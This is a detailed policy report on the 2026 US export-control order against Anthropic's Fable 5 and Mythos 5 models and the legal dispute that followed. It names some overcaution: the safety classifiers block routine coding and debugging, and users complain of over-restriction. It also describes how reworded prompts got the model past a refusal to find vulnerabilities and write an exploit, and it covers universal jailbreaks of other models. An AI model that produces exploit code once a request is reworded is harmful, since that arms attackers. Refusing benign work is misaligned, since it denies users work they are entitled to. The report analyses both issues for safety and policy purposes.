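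On 14 June more than a hundred cybersecurity and technology executives from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google wrote to Lutnick and the national cyber director, asking them to lift the ban. They argued that the government had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it".

AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft lost two models they had just begun to offer. They also waited longer to get Fable 5 back. Anthropic restored it on its own services on 1 July and promised to restore access through the cloud companies as quickly as possible after that.

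The order would have disrupted Anthropic's own work even if the company had found a way to keep serving Americans, because many of its foreign-born employees needed the models for their jobs. According to The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026), Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute for Global Conflict and Cooperation said the order kept even the company's Canadian and British staff from research and development work. Customers with international teams would have faced the same problem. Gloster warned that a blunt restriction could split those teams, delay fixes for flaws and push people towards less transparent workarounds.

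Some observers worried that the order might make AI companies less willing to cooperate with the government. An unnamed cybersecurity lawyer asked Bloomberg Government why a developer would work with officials if it thought their tests were inaccurate and could lead to such drastic action. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that developers might become less open with the government.

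### Reactions in allied countries

The order treated allies and adversaries alike, which puzzled even some experts who favour export controls on advanced AI. In France, former prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and the internet, and warned that whoever controls another country's infrastructure can unplug it. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate in the 2027 presidential election, called the shutdown a "wake-up call". Both responses added to demands for "sovereign AI", meaning models, data and computing infrastructure under a country's own control.

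British politicians drew similar conclusions. The MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 before it became unavailable. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, argued that sovereignty now depended more on "code than cannons", and criticised Britain for putting AI safety ahead of building its own capacity.

The dispute continued the next week at the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, which Amodei and Trump both attended. Amodei, sitting beside President Emmanuel Macron of France, urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" in how they regulated AI. Allied governments called for global cooperation on safety standards. Lutnick, who had signed the order days earlier, was leading talks on the sidelines about expanding access to advanced models, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

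## How serious the bypass was and how it was fixed, June 2026

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later confirmed this. The dispute was over whether the model had given them anything they could not have got elsewhere.

Katie Moussouris, who read Amazon's report for Anthropic, gives the most detailed public description in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused their first request but complied with a differently worded one. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test whether the repairs work.

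A proof of concept is code that demonstrates an exploit, which security teams use to understand and fix flaws. Amazon was mainly concerned about Fable 5's ability to write such code, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Scripts often test a fix by attempting the attack, so the test scripts Moussouris describes and the exploit demonstration Anthropic describes may be the same code.

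### Anthropic's comparison tests

Anthropic checked whether less capable models could do the same things:

| Task in Amazon's report | Less capable models that could do it |
|---|---|
| Finding the vulnerabilities | Many, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 |
| Writing the one exploit demonstration | Every model tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 |

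Haiku 4.5 is a much smaller model than Fable 5, and Kimi K2.7 comes from Moonshot, one of the Chinese companies that Anthropic accused of distillation. An attacker therefore gained nothing on these samples by bypassing Fable 5's safeguards.

The comparison cannot show what the same bypass would do with harder code. If every model passes a test, the test is too easy to tell them apart. Mythos 5 is worrying mainly because it can find flaws that other models miss, and Anthropic rates it above all but the most skilled human experts. A more informative test would check whether the bypass gets Fable 5 to reveal flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic stated that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the results it published with that claim cover only the samples in Amazon's report. It also gave no success rates, which matter because a model that finds a flaw once in fifty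 tries is much less useful than one that finds it every time.

### Disagreement about severity

Moussouris considered the researchers' requests ordinary defensive work and denied that they had bypassed anything. The denial probably goes too far, because Fable 5 refused the first request and then did closely related work. But Moussouris has experience with rules that restrict defensive work by accident. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, restricted "intrusion software" so broadly that it covered vulnerability reporting. Moussouris was in the US expert group that helped win exemptions.

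In a letter reported by SC Media, the security executives who asked the government to lift the order argued instead that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. That is in tension with Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 does this better than any other model. Anthropic argued only that the bypass had not given access to those superior skills. The letter is also weak evidence about the bypass, because Moussouris acknowledged that the colleagues who signed it had not yet read Amazon's report.

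According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order, so its favorable judgment has some value as evidence. But the public knows of this judgment only through Anthropic, and it covers the safeguards as a whole, which could be strong and still have one serious gap.

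The administration thought Amazon had found such a gap. Sources told Axios that the researchers had reached parts of Mythos that threatened national security, and one familiar with the government's thinking called Anthropic "overly confident". None of the officials Axios quoted named a vulnerability that Fable 5 had found but weaker models could not find. They may have had evidence they did not share, including from the other companies that called the government. Based on the public evidence, Anthropic has the better case about the samples in the report, but the question about harder targets remains open.

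### The safety margin

Most cybersecurity work is dual use, meaning that it can help both attackers and defenders. In early July Anthropic published a list of what it wanted Fable 5's classifiers to block:

| Type of request | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, breaking into a network, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block |
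| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests but block a large share |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches | Allow |

Penetration testers do high-risk work every day with their clients' permission. Anthropic planned to block this work in Fable 5 until it had better ways to limit access to trusted users.

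Fable 5's classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, and this safety margin overlaps heavily with low-risk dual use. Because a request has to look clearly safe before the classifiers allow it, a small mistake usually lets through something harmless, whereas a classifier that tried to block exactly the dangerous requests would let through every dangerous one it misjudged. Anthropic made Fable 5's margin much larger than in any earlier launch. In the month before release, it also moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the problem.

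A minor jailbreak reaches only requests within the margin, or sometimes requests of ambiguous purpose just beyond it. Narrow harmful jailbreaks and universal jailbreaks get past the margin. Anthropic usually rates narrow harmful jailbreaks as low to moderate in severity because they limit what an attacker can do. On 30 June, it judged that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then was minor.

The vulnerabilities in Amazon's finding fit the minor category well, since other models could find them. The exploit that Fable 5 wrote is harder to classify. Calling the jailbreak minor is defensible, because even Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit. But the safeguards let the exploit through, although Anthropic intends to block the automatic generation of exploits and lists exploit development as high-risk, outside the margin.

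### The new classifier

The Commerce Department led the technical talks about a fix. The National Security Agency, the national cyber director, the White House science office and the Treasury's chief information officer also took part, Axios reported. One of its sources thought a single technical issue would normally involve far fewer agencies.

Working with the government, Anthropic trained an improved classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. It stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the Fable 5 user sees a notice and gets an answer from Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic expects answers to the few requests that get through to lack the detail an attacker would need.

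Without that last point, 99% would be less reassuring than it sounds. If 1 attempt in 100 succeeded and the attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But repeated attempts would also give Anthropic's monitoring more chances to detect them.

The figure also covers only the technique that Amazon reported. Stanislav Fort, who founded the AI security company AISLE and used to work at Anthropic, said of a later set of fixes at OpenAI that patching closes "those specific attack instances, not the category as a whole" (Kahn, 2026, *U.K. agency finds 'universal jailbreaks'*).

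Anthropic's own tests showed that Opus 4.8, the fallback model, could find the same flaws and write the same exploit. For the samples in Amazon's report, the fix may therefore make little difference to an attacker. It matters more for harder code, where Fable 5 might find flaws that Opus 4.8 would miss.

Anthropic admitted that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which its own list classes as benign. It promised to reduce these false positives but did not say how much they had increased. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had complained that Fable 5 was too restrictive even before the change.

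Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would only make the model worse for defenders. The prediction was too pessimistic about the fix if Anthropic's 99% figure is right, but it was largely correct about the effect on defenders.

Any developer can make its safeguards look stronger by blocking more requests, so a fair assessment has to count harmless requests refused as well as harmful ones answered. On 1 December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that scores how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It includes a test of whether models still refuse when users try common jailbreaking methods.

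### A proposed severity scale

Anthropic drew a practical lesson from the dispute, which was that developers and governments had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Developers could not tell which findings to fix first, and governments had no standard for when to act. On 30 June Anthropic announced that it was drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

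- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already widely available, including weaker AI models.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works for.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique in the first place.

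Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the idea of scoring jailbreaks to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rank flaws in ordinary software.

A few days after the announcement, Anthropic published a fuller draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which added a rule for combining the four scores. An assessor adds up the scores, and the total gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0.

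Assessors may raise the resulting level but never lower it. They might raise it if, for example, a fix would take a long time or the jailbreak becomes much more dangerous when combined with another unfixed one.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have rated as severe. A jailbreak that does the same today is rated CJS-0, because attackers can already find the flaw with any security scanner.

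### Scoring the Amazon finding

The four criteria point in different directions when applied to Amazon's finding:

| Criterion | Reason for a low score | Reason for a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models found the same flaws and wrote the same exploit | Officials believed the bypass reached dangerous parts of Mythos |
| Breadth | The report contained only one exploit | The technique worked on several flaws, in both known and new code |
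| Ease of weaponization | The researchers needed several manual steps to produce test scripts | The prompting itself was simple |
| Discoverability | Amazon reported the technique privately | The technique was easy to find, and the press described it within days |

Under the 30 June proposal, an assessor could have scored capability gain low and discoverability high, with no way to reach an overall rating. Under the July draft, if Anthropic's comparison tests are right, the capability gain is zero, so the finding is rated CJS-0 and the other three criteria do not count.

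If an assessor gave the finding even one point for capability gain, the rating would change greatly, because the scores for ease and discoverability would then count too. By 15 June, when Fortune (2026) described the technique, discoverability would have earned full marks. The rating therefore depends almost entirely on capability gain, the criterion that Anthropic and the government disagreed about. With a shared scale, they would have seen where they disagreed, but they would still have needed tests on harder targets to settle it.

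Measuring capability gain against what is already available also has a drawback, because each powerful model with weak safeguards gives attackers more to start with and so lowers the score of the next jailbreak. If every developer released equally capable and equally unprotected models, a jailbreak of any one of them would score close to zero, even though attackers would be much better equipped.

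Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers contest the severity of jailbreaks reported by outsiders, set their own timetables for fixing them and do not guarantee to act. A common severity scale would give outsiders a firmer basis for arguing, but a developer that scores jailbreaks of its own models would still have an interest in low scores.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes that two government agencies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on other companies' models and rate them. Its four measures mostly resemble Anthropic's, but it adds a new one for whether a jailbreak works only for a single exchange, throughout a conversation or during long tasks that the model carries out as an agent. This is useful for cybersecurity, where a real attack usually takes many steps.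 Depending on the rating, the government would ask for a patch, restrict access to verified users or, in the most serious cases, cut off public access.

By November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had proposed a system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). The criteria are close to those in Anthropic's draft, though it is unclear whether one was based on the other. The system was still a proposal at that point, with no clear sign that developers or governments had adopted it.

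### Whether any model can resist every jailbreak

It is uncertain whether officials ever formally asked Anthropic for perfect safeguards. During the dispute, Axios said one way out was to make sure that nobody could jailbreak Anthropic's models, though it noted that this might be impossible. The Decoder suggested that the government might be demanding this. Fortune (2026) reported a narrower demand on 12 June, that Anthropic fix this particular jailbreak or withdraw the models.

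If they did, no developer could have complied. Anthropic wrote on 12 June that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to narrower jailbreaks and that someone would probably find universal ones eventually. OpenAI also accepts that people will keep finding new jailbreaks. Both companies benefit if the public believes this, but CNAS gives an independent technical reason for it. A model learns from examples which requests to refuse, so it only approximates the line between safe and dangerous requests. Better examples make the approximation more accurate, but the model will always treat some dangerous requests as safe, and attackers can search for them.

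In April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. CNAS, citing Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, reports that the institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days. Anthropic did not count any tester's result as a universal jailbreak, so this jailbreak was presumably narrower.

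In July the institute reported universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 that worked on long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. It often needed only hours to find them, though OpenAI had given it privileged access that ordinary attackers lack. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks, and the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. Kahn judged the reported jailbreaks at least as severe as the Fable 5 bypass. A rule that any jailbreak justifies withdrawing a model would therefore have applied to GPT-5.6 too.

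Newer models can still be jailbroken. In November 2026, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, estimated that a single jailbreak attempt had a 1.4% chance of getting help with chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance from Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

The officials who complained that Anthropic had released Fable 5 knowing that a jailbreak was possible still had a point. If a model's abilities are dangerous enough, the certainty that its safeguards will sometimes fail is a reason not to release it to the public. The argument is weaker for Fable 5, because the known failure exposed no abilities that other models lacked. The government evidently accepted an imperfect safeguard, since it lifted its order after a fix that blocks the reported technique in most cases but not all.

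A more realistic requirement would set a minimum level of resistance. FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave runs, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four models for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test. That result applies only to this test, since the UK institute had broken GPT-5.6 with privileged access. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defences that at least one developer already uses, so no company could dismiss it as impossible.

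## Whether using a model over the internet is an export, June 2026

The June order could cover Anthropic's ordinary customers only if using a model over the internet counts as an export. BIS's earlier guidance suggests it does not, and no court is known to have decided the question.

### What the letter cites

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for "an individually-validated license" before exporting either model to any country or foreign person, as quoted by News Times. He also explained how to apply. He did not mention cybersecurity, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*.

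The letter relies on two provisions:

| Provision | What it allows | Problem with using it here |
|---|---|---|
| 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, a BIS regulation | BIS can require a licence for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, will obtain or use the item | The order covered foreign persons from every country |
| 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act | Commerce can place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security | It is unclear whether Commerce first went through the process for identifying such technology |

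It is not obvious why a Canadian programmer needs a licence under a regulation about Russian and Chinese military intelligence. The government's best answer is that the regulation also covers diversion, in which an item sold to a harmless buyer ends up with a dangerous one. For example, someone in Germany could pass Fable 5's answers to Russia without Anthropic ever knowing.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give the finding of risk a factual basis, but considers requiring a licence on these grounds for every country and use unprecedented. Harvard Law Review adds that the letter did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

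The letter is also unclear about what Anthropic had to stop doing. It covers "sending or taking" a model out of the United States and releasing it to a foreign national. Neither phrase clearly describes a customer asking a chatbot a question. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thought the letter "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". (An API is the connection through which a customer's software uses a model.)

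On that reading, Anthropic could have kept serving customers as long as it kept the model's weights away from foreigners. Anthropic read the order more broadly, and the government apparently did too, since an official later told Axios that Lutnick had wanted the models offline.

### Whether a model is a controlled item

The export regulations cover nearly everything made in the United States, including software, although most of it can be exported to most destinations without a licence. They almost certainly cover Fable 5's weights and code.

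BIS has written only one entry for AI models in its public list of controlled items: 4E091, which covered the weights of certain models. The Biden administration created it in January 2025 through the AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Harvard Law Review describes the rule as rescinded at that point, but BIS did not formally remove the entry until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The June letter did not rely on the entry.

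Mayer Brown notes that if Commerce meant to control the models themselves, not just their weights or source code, it was doing so for the first time. The 2018 Act defines technology as information "necessary" for developing, producing or using another item, while the regulations use "required". For example, the design drawings for a missile part are technology for that part. The letter did not identify any item for which Fable 5 was necessary.

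The regulations list "models" among the forms that technology can take, but this does not help the government much, because the word was already there in 1996, long before anyone could have meant a system like Claude.

### What a user receives

A customer who sends Fable 5 a prompt gets an answer, but not the model's weights or source code. According to Harvard Law Review, treating this exchange as a release of the model's technology is "a considerable stretch."

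BIS took a similar view of cloud services in three advisory opinions, in which it explained how its rules applied to particular companies' questions. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) summarises them:

- In 2009, BIS decided that a company renting out computing power is not the exporter when a customer uses that power to create data and then sends the data abroad.
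- In 2011, it concluded that such a company does not need deemed export licences for foreign IT staff who can see customers' controlled data.
- In 2014, it found that letting people use software in the cloud, without downloading it, is not an export of that software.

The 2014 opinion is the closest to the Fable 5 case, because a Claude subscriber also uses software in the cloud without downloading it. But each opinion depends on its own facts, and the software BIS considered in 2014 could not write a working exploit on request. BIS could also change its position. However, the opinions were still on its website in late June 2026, and the software industry had relied on them for years.

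BIS added a further obstacle in a 2016 rule on the meaning of "release". For a release to occur, a foreigner has to learn something about the technology itself. BIS explained that theoretical or potential access is not enough, and that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release. A visitor who glances at a machine on a factory floor usually does not learn how to build it, and someone who chats with Fable 5 learns even less about how to build the model.

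### Weights, answers and employees

The legal result depends on what the foreign person gets:

| What the foreign person gets | Is it an export? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the weights, sent abroad | Almost certainly | The item itself leaves the country |
| Access to the weights as an employee in the United States | Probably | The company releases technology to the employee, which is a deemed export |
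| An answer containing controlled technical information | Possibly | The answer may itself be technology |
| Ordinary use of the model over the internet | Probably not | No part of the model reaches the user |

Rozenshtein considers the model's weights the best fit for export controls. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model without Anthropic's safeguards or monitoring. A control on weights would affect Anthropic's foreign employees but not ordinary customers. Rozenshtein warns that it could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

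The order treated foreign employees alike, although their legal positions could differ depending on their work. A French engineer in San Francisco who works directly with the weights probably receives controlled technology, but a French colleague in the sales team who asks Claude to tidy up a spreadsheet receives only what a customer would.

A single answer from a model could be an export, depending on its content, even if access to the model is not. An American engineer who emails controlled design data to a foreign buyer is exporting it, and it should make no difference whether the engineer or Claude wrote the document. A French recipe or a summary of a contract would not be an export.

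### The government's best arguments

Rozenshtein uses this last point to build what may be the government's strongest case. If technology includes information necessary to develop or use controlled cyberattack tools, some of Fable 5's answers might count as technology. Users receive those answers, so the government would not have to show that they also receive the model. The argument has some substance, since international rules already restrict certain kinds of intrusion software.

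Harvard Law Review replies that Lutnick's letter names the two models and does not mention individual answers. The letter also does not specify which controlled items the answers would help to develop. Most of the answers that worried the government did not yet exist on 12 June, so a user had at most potential access to them, and BIS had said that potential access was not a release. The argument would support a narrower order much better, such as one requiring a licence to give foreign users working exploit code.

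The government could also argue that access to Claude could in effect let a competitor extract the technology through distillation, which means training its own model on Claude's answers. Much of the evidence for this comes from Anthropic's own disclosures about Chinese companies.

Harvard Law Review responds by comparing the model to ordinary software. Computers run object code, which is a translated version of a program's source code. A skilled person can, with considerable work, partly reconstruct the source code from the object code, but the deemed export rule still excludes object code. Harvard Law Review argues that, by the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a chat with Claude a controlled release.

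The comparison works best for foreigners inside the United States. Sending object code abroad can still be an export because a copy of the program leaves the country, whereas no copy of Fable 5 leaves. A distiller also needs a huge number of answers, and gets a different model that behaves somewhat like Claude. Distillation might justify limits on bulk access, but it is a poor reason to cut off a subscriber who asks ten questions a day.

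The government could also argue that if Anthropic's safeguards cannot reliably stop Fable 5 from giving foreigners dangerous answers, the only sure way to prevent those exports is to stop foreigners from using the model. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce would need this argument to defend a blanket ban. The argument depends on how serious Amazon's bypass was, which is only partly clear from the public evidence.

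Even if the safeguards were weak, Commerce would need a law that lets it act. Phillips-Robins argues that export laws "are not a roving license to ban unsafe products" and that an administration worried about dangerous models should ask Congress for new laws. Rozenshtein called the government's legal framework at least "facially plausible", but he wrote that the day before the letter became public.

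### Published software and other laws

Anthropic might also have had a defence, because the regulations do not apply to software that its maker has published. Harvard Law Review considers this defence plausible, since Fable 5 was available to the general public.

The exception fits Fable 5 imperfectly, because it is meant for software that people can pass on freely, and Anthropic kept the weights secret, banned unapproved resale and excluded some countries. It would not help with Mythos 5 at all, because only approved partners could use that model. The exception is still awkward for the government, because if every chat releases the model to the user, Anthropic had already released Fable 5 to very many members of the public before the order arrived.

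The government could have looked to other laws, such as the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, under which the Treasury Department enforces sanctions. Its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the Act does not let the government restrict "informational materials", a category that arguably includes a chatbot's answers. The Treasury also has no close equivalent of an "is informed" letter, so it could not have acted against one company in quite the same way.

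Mayer Brown suggests a more conventional approach for future models. BIS could use 0Y521, its temporary category for newly important items, to publish technical thresholds that apply to every developer. Companies would then know in advance which models concerned the government.

### The Remote Access Security Act

On 12 January 2026, five months before the order, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The House had passed an earlier version in September 2024, but the Senate did not act on it.

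The bill's supporters were mainly worried about Chinese companies using restricted American chips in data centres outside China. The sponsor, Mike Lawler, told the House that "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items", according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Bill Huizenga, another Republican, argued that a company that cannot buy a technology should not be able to rent it.

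The bill suggests that using something remotely is not already an export, since BIS would otherwise have little need for it. Mayer Brown agrees and thinks the letter relied on a power that Congress was still considering whether to grant. The reasoning applies at least as well to models as to chips, because someone who rents a chip can run any program on it, while a Claude subscriber only gets answers from a program that Anthropic runs.

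The bill is not conclusive, though, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power that an agency may already have. One of the bill's Democratic supporters, Gabe Amo, said only that existing laws "do not explicitly cover" remote access. A 2026 vote in one chamber is also weak evidence of what Congress meant when it passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018. BIS itself had for years treated cloud services as outside its rules, which is stronger evidence than the bill.

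The House and Senate versions would have very different effects on AI models. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, compares them:

| | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Whose access BIS could control | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people linked to China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran or North Korea |
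| Items covered | Everything subject to the export regulations | Only items on BIS's public control list |
| Services covered | Access through any network connection | Rented computing infrastructure |
| Would it cover use of Fable 5? | Apparently yes | No |

IAPS wants the Senate to add managed services for training models, because a Chinese company could use one instead of renting bare servers. Adding ordinary software services would give BIS clear authority over access to AI models. IAPS is more cautious about these and thinks Congress should set careful limits if it adds them.

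The House bill would have put the June order on firmer legal ground, but the Commerce Secretary would first have to determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Latham & Watkins expects that BIS would then have to write regulations specifying which items need a licence and for whom. Commerce would also have to keep the relevant congressional committees informed about planned regulations, but would not need their approval.

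The House bill is still with the Senate Banking Committee, according to PolicySoup's tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate version went to the same committee. On 25 June, nearly two weeks after the Anthropic letter, FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, still argued that BIS had "no authority to require a license" for training AI models on American chips remotely. In November BIS issued a rule aimed at such remote use, but the rule works by controlling the chips that go into data centres.

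### Why a provider complies first

Lutnick warned in the letter that "failure to comply will result in prompt criminal and civil penalties". Under the Export Control Reform Act, a wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The maximum civil penalty for each violation is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also take away a company's right to export.

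These penalties can add up quickly for a company with millions of users. If Anthropic had kept serving 10,000 foreign customers and BIS had counted each one as a single violation, the maximum civil penalty would have been at least $3 billion. Executives would also have faced some personal risk, because after receiving the letter they could hardly have claimed not to know about the requirement.

A company can normally challenge a federal agency under the Administrative Procedure Act. That law generally requires agencies to give notice of new rules and invite comments, and it lets judges overturn arbitrary decisions. But the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's work under it from both provisions. A company can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded the powers Congress gave it.

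Such arguments rarely succeed. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), Esquel, a Chinese clothing manufacturer, argued that BIS had no power to blacklist it over alleged forced labour. The federal appeals court in Washington required the company to show that BIS had violated a clear and mandatory limit in the statute, and refused to suspend the blacklisting. Under that standard, a judge who found the government's definition of "export" unconvincing might still uphold it. Anthropic would have had a better argument than Esquel, since BIS's own opinions contradict the letter, but it could not have counted on winning.

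A lawsuit would also have taken time, and Anthropic had other reasons to avoid one. It had filed confidentially for a stock market listing a few weeks earlier, at a valuation of more than $900 billion, and a criminal investigation could have disrupted the listing. It would also have been suing the department that could grant it a licence or withdraw the order. Anthropic complied within hours and then negotiated.

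### Questions from Congress

On 18 June, House Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and House Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin sent Lutnick 12 questions about the order. They asked for answers by 26 June, according to *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office.

The most important legal question was about the provision on emerging technology, which the four members understood to require consultation between agencies and public notice before Commerce identifies a technology as subject to control. They asked whether Commerce had taken these steps for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and, if not, why it thought it could skip them. If they are right about the law, Commerce would have to rely mainly on the military intelligence regulation, which fits a worldwide ban poorly.

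They also asked for the evidence of a military intelligence risk, and asked whether other models had the same capability, what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted, and whether Commerce planned to send similar letters to other developers.

Asked about Amazon's warning at a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, S&P Global reported. When members pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he replied that CAISI handled such assessments. It is unclear how this fits with Anthropic's statement that CAISI's researchers found even the original safeguards extraordinarily strong. The researchers may have had concerns about the model other than its safeguards, but Commerce has not published its evaluation.

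The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler said that "is informed" letters do not necessarily go through the same process. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies. Kessler said developers had learned something useful from the letter, namely that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the June executive order, which is officially voluntary.

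### Legion LegalTech v. United States

An Anthropic customer sued the government before Anthropic did. Legion LegalTech, a start-up in San Jose, California, makes AI tools for lawyers, and some of its software developers are Canadians working from Canada. It filed the suit on 23 June in the federal court in Washington and named Lutnick among the defendants, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*.

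Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Administrative Procedure Act. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion also claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5. Legion asked the court to cancel the order and sought a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the order while the case continued.

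Legion's best argument was that using a model over the internet is not an export. Its other arguments looked harder to win. For its claim under the Administrative Procedure Act, Legion had to overcome the exemption for export controls, perhaps by arguing that the exemption does not cover an order about something that is not an export. Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials, but the protection for such materials comes from the emergency powers law, which Lutnick did not rely on in his letter.

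A court grants a preliminary injunction only if the applicant is likely to suffer irreparable harm without it. Legion described its harm as "immediate, irreparable and existential", arguing that AI develops so fast that a company can never catch up after losing access to a model. "Existential" seems exaggerated, since Fable 5 had been available for only three days and Anthropic's older models still worked. But the order directly affected Legion because it had Canadian developers. A customer with only American staff would have had a harder case, because the order did not cover them and the government could have blamed Anthropic for cutting them off.

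Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June, a week after Legion filed its suit. Courts do not normally rule on an order that is no longer in force. Legion could argue that the dispute might recur, because Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments (Spencer Fane, *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, 2026). No ruling in the case was publicly known by early December 2026.

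## Why Anthropic could not separate users by nationality, June and July 2026

Anthropic did not know which of its customers were foreign nationals, and it had about 90 minutes to find out. Its statement on 12 June said only that it was disabling both models for everyone "to ensure compliance". Mayer Brown reported that blocking only foreigners was not technically feasible on short notice. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, overstated the difficulty slightly when it called compliance "completely impossible". With several weeks, Anthropic could have confirmed that many individual subscribers were American, though it could not have done so for the staff and customers of every business that uses Claude.

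### What a subscription reveals

Anthropic collects a name, an email address and a phone number when someone opens an account, and payment details when someone buys a subscription. It also automatically receives technical data, including the time zone and the IP address, from which it can estimate the user's location. An older version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* lists all of these. R Street notes that registration does not include a question about nationality.

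Each item is weak evidence of nationality:

- **Email address:** anyone can open an account with a large email service from almost any country.
- **Phone number:** the country code shows where the number was issued, and foreign residents usually get local numbers.
- **Payment card:** the card number identifies the bank and its country, but American banks also serve foreigners.
- **IP address:** it gives an approximate location, which a user can disguise with a virtual private network (VPN).

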